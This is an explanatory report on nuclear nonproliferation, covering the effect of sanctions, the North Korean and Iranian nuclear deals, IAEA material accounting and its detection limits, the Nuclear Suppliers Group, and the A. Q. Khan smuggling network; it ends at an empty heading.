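Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders consider the likely punishment before they start a nuclear weapons program, so a government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions will usually not start one. The governments that go ahead and end up under sanctions have little to lose or want the bomb very badly. Judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed therefore underestimates their effect, because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred.

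Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American sanctions, and also studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. He dates the credible threat of sanctions from 1976, when Congress began passing laws that required penalties for states that took certain steps toward a bomb. He found that dependence discouraged new programs much more after 1976 than before, as his argument predicts.

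The number of new programs also fell sharply. According to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980. Only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, and neither depended much on the United States. Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007, is not in the data but would fit the pattern.

Sanctions can still stop an existing program if they surprise the government that runs it. South Korea and Taiwan both started their programs before the laws of the 1970s and had little reason to expect sanctions. Miller reaches the same conclusion about dependent states in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, from the histories of Taiwan and Pakistan. But the threat must also remain credible. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and largely stopped pressing it about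 the bomb.

*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) collects four scholars' reviews of Miller's later book on the subject. The reviewers broadly accepted that the threat of sanctions had deterred some states but questioned how much of the decline it explained. Julia Macdonald pointed out that supplier countries had tightened controls on nuclear exports in the same years. Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which also wanted to stop the spread. Matthew Fuhrmann suspected that the comparison before and after 1976 might pick up some of the NPT's effect, although Miller's result held after controlling for NPT membership.

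Solingen's theory raises another difficulty. Miller describes the states that pursued weapons after the late 1970s as "insulated, inward-looking regimes", which are also the governments Solingen would expect to pursue them. A trading country may stay unarmed because it fears American sanctions or because its leaders care more about growth than weapons, and the statistics can't easily separate the two explanations.

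Rewards may work better than punishment once a state has a nuclear weapons program. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) tracked states seeking nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2012 and recorded whether they expanded or cut back their nuclear capability each year. The table shows how often they cut back in the year after each policy was used.

| Policy toward the weapons-seeking state | Cut back with the policy | Cut back without it |
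|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Limited defense agreement | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| Foreign aid | 5.9% | 9.2% |

Of these four, only nuclear cooperation agreements still had a statistically clear effect after Petrovics adjusted for the other policies and the time period. Sanctions had no detectable effect, as Miller would predict for states that had already decided to go ahead. Petrovics also reports that military threats backfired, with 23 percent of threatened states expanding their programs, but that figure rests on only 26 observations, six of them expansions.

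The results for cooperation may also have a selection problem. Governments are more likely to sign nuclear agreements with states they already trust, and those states may be more willing to cut back their nuclear programs anyway. Coe adds that rewards, like sanctions, have to depend on what the other side does. He argues that American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits even if they continued their programs.

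### The bargains with North Korea and Iran

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its small reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led group would supply two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was running. The United States and North Korea also promised to move toward normal relations.

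The freeze held for eight years. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller blames both sides for its collapse. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits, including sanctions relief, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the power reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had started a secret enrichment program. Miller says this began after the American delays, while defenders of a harder line see it as proof that North Korea never meant to give up the bomb.

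The United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002 and then stopped oil shipments to it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and separated the plutonium in its stored used fuel. In September 2005 it agreed in principle to abandon its weapons in exchange for aid and security assurances. The deal stalled within weeks, partly because the United States had acted against a bank in Macau that held North Korean money. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

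The Agreed Framework failed to disarm North Korea, but it achieved more than its reputation suggests. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

Iran accepted tighter limits in July 2015, in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than about 200 kilograms of it. It also cut the number of centrifuges in use by about half, redesigned a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and accepted unusually close inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other governments lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and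 that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles.

Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. It stayed within the limits for about a year, hoping that the European governments could make up for the lost trade, and then began to exceed them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions that August, and they took effect in late September.

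Petrovics used the statistical results to estimate what would have happened if Iran and North Korea had received the assurances and civilian cooperation they asked for in 2005. The estimated odds of a cutback rose by more than 40 percent for Iran and 25 percent for North Korea. These are extrapolations from other countries and years, and the starting odds were low. Iran's behavior between 2015 and 2019 is better evidence that a determined government will accept limits when it gets something in return.

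Miller's commentary concludes from these deals that a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying, and the same is true of sanctions. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi gave up his program that year and was overthrown in 2011 after a NATO air campaign. Any government considering a similar bargain now has to ask whether the next American president will honor it.

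### Demand in 2026

For most of the nuclear age, the United States was both the main protector of capable states and the main source of pressure on them. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) warned that it was losing influence in both roles because allies trusted its promises less, countries were finding ways around its sanctions, and Russia and China could sell reactors with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) is more alarming. It describes a collapsing international order, weakening alliances and more states debating the value of a bomb.

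South Korea has the most open debate about building a bomb. Around 70 percent of the public has favored one in recent surveys, though officials and experts are much less keen. In 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that the country might build one if the North Korean threat grew. The United States responded by giving South Korea a larger part in nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and good missiles but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process that could lead to both, for peaceful use.

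Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Saudi Arabia has a much smaller nuclear industry than South Korea and would need years of work or foreign help to build a bomb. It has also sought protection, signing a mutual defense pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025. Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan complained in 2019 that other countries had nuclear missiles while his was not supposed to. Turkey is in NATO and has no enrichment plant, and a Russian company is building its first nuclear power station.

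European politicians have mostly discussed replacing or supplementing the American guarantee. In March 2025, President Emmanuel Macron offered to open a debate on how French nuclear weapons could protect other European countries, and German and Polish leaders welcomed the offer. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, also suggested that his country should look at its own nuclear options. Germany would have to break both the NPT and the 1990 treaty on its reunification to build a bomb.

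How worrying these debates are depends on which explanation of restraint is right. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that security concerns explain much of what Sagan attributed to domestic politics and norms. Farago warns the United States against counting on democracy or norms to restrain allies who face growing nuclear threats. Sagan was more hopeful that established norms would change slowly and could delay a reaction to a new threat. Polls in South Korea, a democracy and longtime NPT member, suggest that neither democracy nor membership has done much to reduce public demand for nuclear weapons.

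Economic dependence is a stronger reason to expect restraint. South Korea depends on trade and imports the fuel for its reactors, so sanctions could hurt it badly. But the United States would have to be willing to sanction an ally whose support it wants against China. Brewer and colleagues thought the United States might hesitate, as it had with Pakistan.

Weaker confidence in American guarantees also makes threats to withdraw them less effective. Such threats worked on West Germany and South Korea because both governments believed they would keep American protection if they complied. An ally that expects to lose that protection whatever it does has less reason to give up a bomb.

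## Keeping account of declared nuclear material

Persuasion can fail, so the NPT also relies on IAEA safeguards, which work much like an audit. The agency first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State, and borrowed its methods from the plant's customers. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), power companies were already sending agents to watch the measurements because their payments depended on how much material the plant recovered.

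### An inspection from start to finish

A state has to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. It then describes the facility's layout, the kind and amount of material it will hold, and the route the material will take through it. Inspectors compare this description with the actual building. At Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant, they scanned pipes and chambers with a laser so they could check for changes later.

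The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and periodically take inventory of what is inside. The agency also chooses the points where measurements matter most, such as the tank that receives dissolved fuel. The operator records every movement of material, and the state uses those records in its reports to the IAEA.

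When inspectors visit, they compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then compare both with the material itself. This is fairly easy at a power reactor, where the uranium and plutonium are inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. Enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants handle gases, liquids and powders, so inspectors weigh containers, measure the volume of liquid in tanks, take radiation readings and send small samples to a laboratory.

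Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can usually rely on their last measurement. Specialists call this continuity of knowledge. The IAEA has lost it for Iran's highly enriched uranium, as Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's board in June 2026.

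The cameras film storage ponds, hatches and loading areas. Plant workers appear in the pictures, but the agency is looking for movements of material. It does not vet the workers. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) points out that the state decides who may enter sensitive areas and that this is outside the IAEA's formal authority. People who never go near a nuclear site do not appear in the system.

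For many states, the IAEA concludes each year only that the nuclear material they declared stayed in peaceful use. States that have accepted the stricter voluntary rules, called the Additional Protocol, can receive a "broader conclusion" that *all* their nuclear material did. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have this broader conclusion and that the IAEA is still evaluating another 63. The agency may inspect some plants in the 75 states less intensively. It draws no conclusion about some states with little or no nuclear material, because they still have an outdated agreement that restricts inspections. For 2025, it also drew no conclusion about the material at several Iranian plants.

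### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The significant quantity is a planning figure that includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture. Writers often describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb, which Moore (2025) calls a mistake in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

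The agency also has timeliness goals, which set how soon it should detect that a significant quantity is missing. They depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming that it had already built and tested everything else. The table combines the glossary's figures with the goals listed by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

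| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg (about two fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor) | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

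The IAEA's detection goals roughly match the time needed to manufacture weapon parts, except when the material is already metal. A well-prepared state could then finish the parts in seven to ten days, so the IAEA could meet its one-month goal and still detect the diversion too late. The IAEA may also allow itself more time in states that have received the broader conclusion.

Critics also think the quantities are too high. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the IAEA to cut its quantities to about an eighth, a proposal discussed in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

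The IAEA justifies the figures by saying that they allow for losses. Moore gives a more practical reason for keeping them. Lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would require inspectors to visit about twice as often. Member states, which already underfund the agency, would have to pay for the extra visits, so any change would be politically difficult. This explains why the figures have survived, but it doesn't show that they are right. If a state can make a weapon with less than 8 kilograms, the IAEA could meet its goal and still miss a bomb's worth of plutonium.

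### When the error is larger than a bomb

The basic calculation in material accounting is simple:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 kilograms left. If the operator finds only 518, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but they may also be stuck inside the equipment or lost in waste, or one of the measurements may have been slightly off. The difference can even be negative, meaning the operator finds more plutonium than expected.

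To interpret a gap of 2 kilograms, inspectors need to know how accurate the measurements are. At a small plant the error may be well below a significant quantity. *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson 2009) gives the example of a large plant, Rokkasho, which is planned to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About one percent of that fuel is plutonium, or 8,000 kilograms, so a one percent error in measuring the plutonium is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, has said that even an error of 0.7 or 0.8 percent would be far too large to meet the goal.

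A loss has to be considerably larger than the typical error before inspectors can be confident that it is real. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. If errors follow the usual bell curve, keeping false alarms down to 5 percent means setting the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. A real loss must then be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. Adding the two gives the formula:

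*smallest loss that accounting reliably detects = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between stocktakings*

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to Rokkasho, assuming a one percent error and one stocktaking a year, and got 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. (His answer implies that the plant would process about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly less than Johnson's round number.) On the same assumptions, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time if 8 kilograms were missing and 5 percent of the time if nothing were missing, so the test is almost useless for a loss that small.

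The IAEA used to acknowledge the problem by setting a looser goal for each plant, based on what its instruments could detect. It had dropped these goals by 1991. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longtime critic of reprocessing, suspects that dropping them helped hide how poor the figures were.

Taking stock more often would help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between counts. Marvin Miller calculated that weekly stocktaking could reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did this weekly would never have time to operate. Operators can instead estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accounting. For Rokkasho, the IAEA planned to check such estimates about every ten days. However, the operator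 can't sample all the tanks at once, and had to build scale models of some equipment to learn how to estimate its contents.

### What cameras and monitors add

Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved "always recognized" that measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial plant. The IAEA therefore tried to verify that Rokkasho was operating as Japan had declared. Plutonium has to pass through particular canals, tanks and doors, and instruments along these routes may detect a diversion too small to stand out in the yearly accounts.

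These instruments track the fuel from the moment it arrives. Twelve cameras cover the storage ponds from above, and six underwater cameras show whether shipping containers leave empty. Radiation detectors in the canals show whether used fuel is moving in or out. More cameras and detectors track the fuel to the machine that cuts it up. Monitors then track the liquid in the tanks, and other detectors provide estimates of how much plutonium is leaving in the waste. In all, the plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Inspectors can also arrive at short notice and take random samples.

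Several independent records are harder to fake than one. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The operator controlled the charts, but Ehinger and Johnson think falsifying so many consistently would have taken great effort.

It is hard to say how much of the gap these measures close, because nobody can calculate a detection probability for cameras, seals and surprise visits combined as simply as Marvin Miller did for the accounts. Kuperman and colleagues consider the measures useful but no substitute for better accounting. They note that cameras and seals cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant's maze of pipes, valves and pumps, and that one of Rokkasho's plutonium monitoring systems had an error of 6 percent.

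The system also depends on the state's cooperation. Rokkasho's safeguards team called "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in its success. Lyman objects that inspectors could not expect this from a state that wanted a bomb. Even friendly states keep some things from inspectors. In 2004 Brazil hid much of the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets, and Brazil and the inspectors took months to agree on terms for a visit.

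The IAEA also learned at Rokkasho that adding safeguards late is expensive. During testing, inspectors found that air collecting under metal sleeves in the main measuring tank was distorting the readings, so the operator had to cut the sleeves away. Many instruments originally had little protection against tampering, and adding it raised their cost significantly. Reviewing the camera images took so much time that Ehinger and Johnson recommend fewer cameras in future plants. They conclude that well-trained inspectors walking around the plant were the most valuable resource.

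### Scale and cost

The worldwide system is small for what it covers. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 on-site verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples taken by inspectors, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

The IAEA worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days at such sites in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 11 days per site, but the time is divided very unevenly. When Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai was running, for example, the agency kept an inspector there on every shift.

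In the early 2020s, the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards was around €150 million a year, and some governments voluntarily contributed more. Operators and states pay much of the remaining cost, including their own accounting staff and part of the equipment. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards grow every year, and the IAEA complains that its funding has not kept up.

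### Missing plutonium and what it proves

Large accounting gaps have appeared several times, even in countries with advanced technology. By 1994 the operator of a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium, most of it apparently powder stuck inside the plant's sealed work cabinets. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open and measure the powder. The operator resisted until an American advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kilograms, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

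The nearby reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the used fuel should have contained. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kilograms of this to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kilograms unexplained. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely.

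At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accounting staff saw the first sign of trouble in March 2005, while several of the plant's safety detectors were not working. This was a partial success for material accounting, but it came far too late. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also missed the leak, though they shared the IAEA's goal of detecting missing material within a month.

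None of these cases produced public evidence that anyone had taken plutonium. They show that plants can lose track of many bombs' worth of plutonium for months or years, and that inspectors hesitate to treat a gap as a violation. Inspectors have some reason to hesitate, since most gaps have innocent causes and a false accusation would be serious. But a state that was diverting plutonium could offer the same innocent explanations.

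There is no public evidence that any state has secretly taken a bomb's worth of material from a plant under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors would probably have noticed such a diversion at a reactor, where they count fuel assemblies, but they might have missed one at a large reprocessing plant, so the lack of a known diversion is much weaker evidence there. Few plants have this problem so far. When Lyman wrote in 2005, Rokkasho was the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards, and Japan has shown little sign of wanting a bomb. This problem would matter more if other states built similar plants.

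Iraq, which wanted a bomb, built secret facilities in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. This suggests that it thought taking material from the inspected sites was too risky or would yield too little. Iraq's case also shows that inspectors can find the accounts in order at every declared plant and still miss a weapons program elsewhere in the country.

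## Controlling the trade in nuclear equipment

A state that builds a secret plant usually has to buy some of the equipment abroad, so governments also try to control who sells nuclear technology to whom. In the early decades of civilian nuclear power, governments were more interested in selling the technology than in controlling its sale.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Under the Atoms for Peace program that followed, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Officials also saw the program as a source of influence, and argued in a 1957 National Security Council report that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. In *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*,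 Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped write American nonproliferation law, calls the policy "misguided" and says that hopes of prosperity obscured the dangers.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether this sharing helped spread the bomb. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. But a country can sign an agreement without receiving a reactor. The main type of American agreement is only a framework and does not authorize any particular transfer, according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks. Governments that already wanted a bomb may also have sought more agreements.

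*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) looked only at "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or a large supply of weapons-grade material. Countries that had received it were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as otherwise similar countries. Among countries that already had weapons programs, recipients were about four times as likely to acquire them as non-recipients. A substantial industrial base raised the likelihood even more, by a factor of about thirty.

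Kroenig found twelve countries that had received such help. China, Israel and Pakistan had nuclear weapons by 2000, when his data end, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, never built any. The result therefore depends on three countries, although it held when he removed each of them in turn. It is also hard to separate the effect of the help from the determination of a government that seeks it. Still, Israel shows how much such help can achieve. In 1958 it had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel had a bomb.

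Nuclear power stations seem to matter much less. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller counts 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 that pursued them after 1954, only five had started an energy program first. Miller argues that power reactors attract inspectors and spies, and that they make a country depend on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off. His findings don't necessarily contradict Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann also counted research reactors and training. The plutonium for India's first bomb came from a research reactor.

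### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run, both under agreements for peaceful cooperation. A month after the test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked how to stop the technology from spreading and what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. Kissinger apparently had no answer, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

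The NPT covered exports of nuclear material and equipment but not of know-how. A committee of exporters had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods that should go abroad only under IAEA safeguards, but the list also left out know-how. France, a major exporter, had joined neither the treaty nor the committee, and rival exporters feared losing sales to France if their own rules were stricter. French companies were arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, while West Germany was negotiating a large nuclear deal with Brazil.

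French diplomats did not want to look like members of a cartel of nuclear "haves". Kissinger won them over by promising that the suppliers would meet confidentially, decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

By the end of the year they had agreed on guidelines. Members would export items on the trigger list only under IAEA safeguards and only to buyers that promised not to make nuclear explosives. They would also show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, including sites that used no imported equipment. France refused because this would impose the NPT's rules on countries that had rejected the treaty, and the group did not adopt the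 condition until 1992.

The new approach worked best against sales of whole plants. In the 1970s the United States objected to proposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that in every case the United States blocked at least part of the sale or secured tighter safeguards.

But the guidelines did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The group also stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. They met again only after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq's weapons program relied on dual-use imports, and added a dual-use list in 1992.

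### How governments check a sale

Suppose a company makes inverters, electronic devices that control the speed of motors. Many industries use them, and some types can run centrifuges. Before exporting an inverter, the company checks whether it is on its government's control list. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group base their control lists on two that the group maintains, one for specialized nuclear items and one for dual-use goods.

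If the inverter is on the list, the company applies to its own government for a license. Officials look at the buyer, the destination and the stated use, and they may consult intelligence agencies. They can refuse the license or attach conditions, such as a written promise not to resell the goods. For specialized nuclear items, the buyer's country must also let the IAEA apply safeguards. Members are supposed to tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't just go to another country. The United States has used a similar licensing system for advanced AI chips.

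A list can't cover everything useful in a weapons program, so in 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule, under which members should also require a license for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive. Customs officers then check what leaves the country. If a suspicious cargo gets past them, governments can try to stop the ship, which they call interdiction. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to help governments cooperate on interdiction.

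These checks apply to exporters, their customers and their cargo, and most people never encounter them. Intelligence agencies do spy on individuals they suspect of buying for a weapons program.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors or courts, and its guidelines are voluntary. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* recounts that Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 even though 32 of the 34 members had said this would contradict Russia's commitments. In 2008 the members made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. They agreed to allow nuclear exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, even though it had still not joined the NPT and kept its weapons.

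### Khan builds a network

The worst failure of export control began with a theft from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work for a Urenco subcontractor in the Netherlands. Within a week he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, without official clearance but with his employers' consent, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year Urenco asked him to translate documents on an advanced German centrifuge and left him alone with them for 16 days.

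Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he was hired because he kept asking about work that wasn't his. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer writes that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had never received a proper summons.

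Pakistan could not make much of the equipment itself, so Khan bought it from European companies, including some he knew from Urenco. He later boasted that the suppliers had "begged us to purchase their goods." Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, and the American and British governments did not discover the extent of its purchases until later that year. Some of the purchases were legal because the trigger list left out dual-use goods such as inverters.

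In November 1978 Britain and the United States asked the other suppliers to stop selling Pakistan this equipment. The United States sent about 300 such requests over three years, according to the National Security Archive. Williamson (1981) told the American arms control agency in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* that the requests had stopped some shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland. A 1978 letter, summarized in Nonproarchive's *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), objected that inverters had many industrial uses, that several countries made them, and that refusing to sell them might only delay Pakistan.

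### From buyer to seller

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed and selling the surplus. Iran was the first known customer, from about 1987. According to openDemocracy, it bought designs but struggled to buy the parts elsewhere, and in 1993 it returned to the network for machines and components. Khan also seems to have offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, possibly in exchange for missile technology.

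Libya's order was much larger. In 1997 Khan agreed to supply a complete bomb-making program for about $100 million, including an enrichment plant whose planned size grew to 10,000 centrifuges. Each centrifuge had about 100 parts, so the network had to find or make roughly a million. It had them made in several countries and shipped many through Dubai. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the network relied on places with weak export laws and gave false information about the final customer. A Malaysian company that made some of the parts said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

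In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya also received plans for a warhead that China had tested in 1966, and Libya later handed over the plans in two plastic shopping bags.

Western intelligence agencies had some of this information for years. The CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran, but American officials thought his travels mostly concerned imports. In 1998 they found evidence of his dealings with North Korea. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts and suspected that Libya was a customer. According to George Tenet, then the CIA director, agents later got inside Khan's home and offices.

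Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times, "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time" (*A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, 2005). Officials who wanted to wait hoped to learn enough to destroy the whole network, and intelligence agencies wanted to protect their sources. The United States also needed Pakistan's help, first against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and then against al-Qaeda after 2001.

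Waiting eventually helped investigators expose much of the network, but the delay had serious consequences. Libya received the warhead plans at least 18 months after the agencies identified it as a suspected customer. Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought. Members of the network also noticed in 2002 that they were under surveillance and began destroying records, so some customers may remain unknown.

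### The BBC China and Libya's decision

In March 2003 a son of Muammar Qaddafi approached British intelligence and offered to talk about Libya's weapons. The talks were still unresolved in August, when the British learned that a shipment was about to leave Malaysia. American satellites tracked it, and on 4 October the German cargo ship carrying it, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of five containers and had the containers unloaded. Inside were parts for about 1,000 centrifuges.

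Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs on 19 December. American officials said the seizure had finally convinced Qaddafi, but he also wanted relief from sanctions, and his government had opened the talks months before the seizure. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the London think tank RUSI, makes the more limited claim that the seizure showed the Libyans how much the West knew and left them less room to maneuver. The seizure also gave Washington and London evidence against Khan that they could use without exposing all their sources.

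The authorities didn't catch everything. In March 2004 the same ship delivered another container of centrifuge parts to Libya, and Qaddafi reported it himself.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest, and Pakistan refused to let outside investigators question him. Musharraf's government said Khan had acted alone, which is hard to believe because Pakistan's military had exempted some programs from normal export controls and officers had traveled with Khan to North Korea.

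In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports and goods passing through its territory. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines apply only to its members, but the resolution also binds countries such as Malaysia, which Khan had used. States still decide how strict to be, and the committee that reviews their reports cannot punish them. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

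### What the controls achieved

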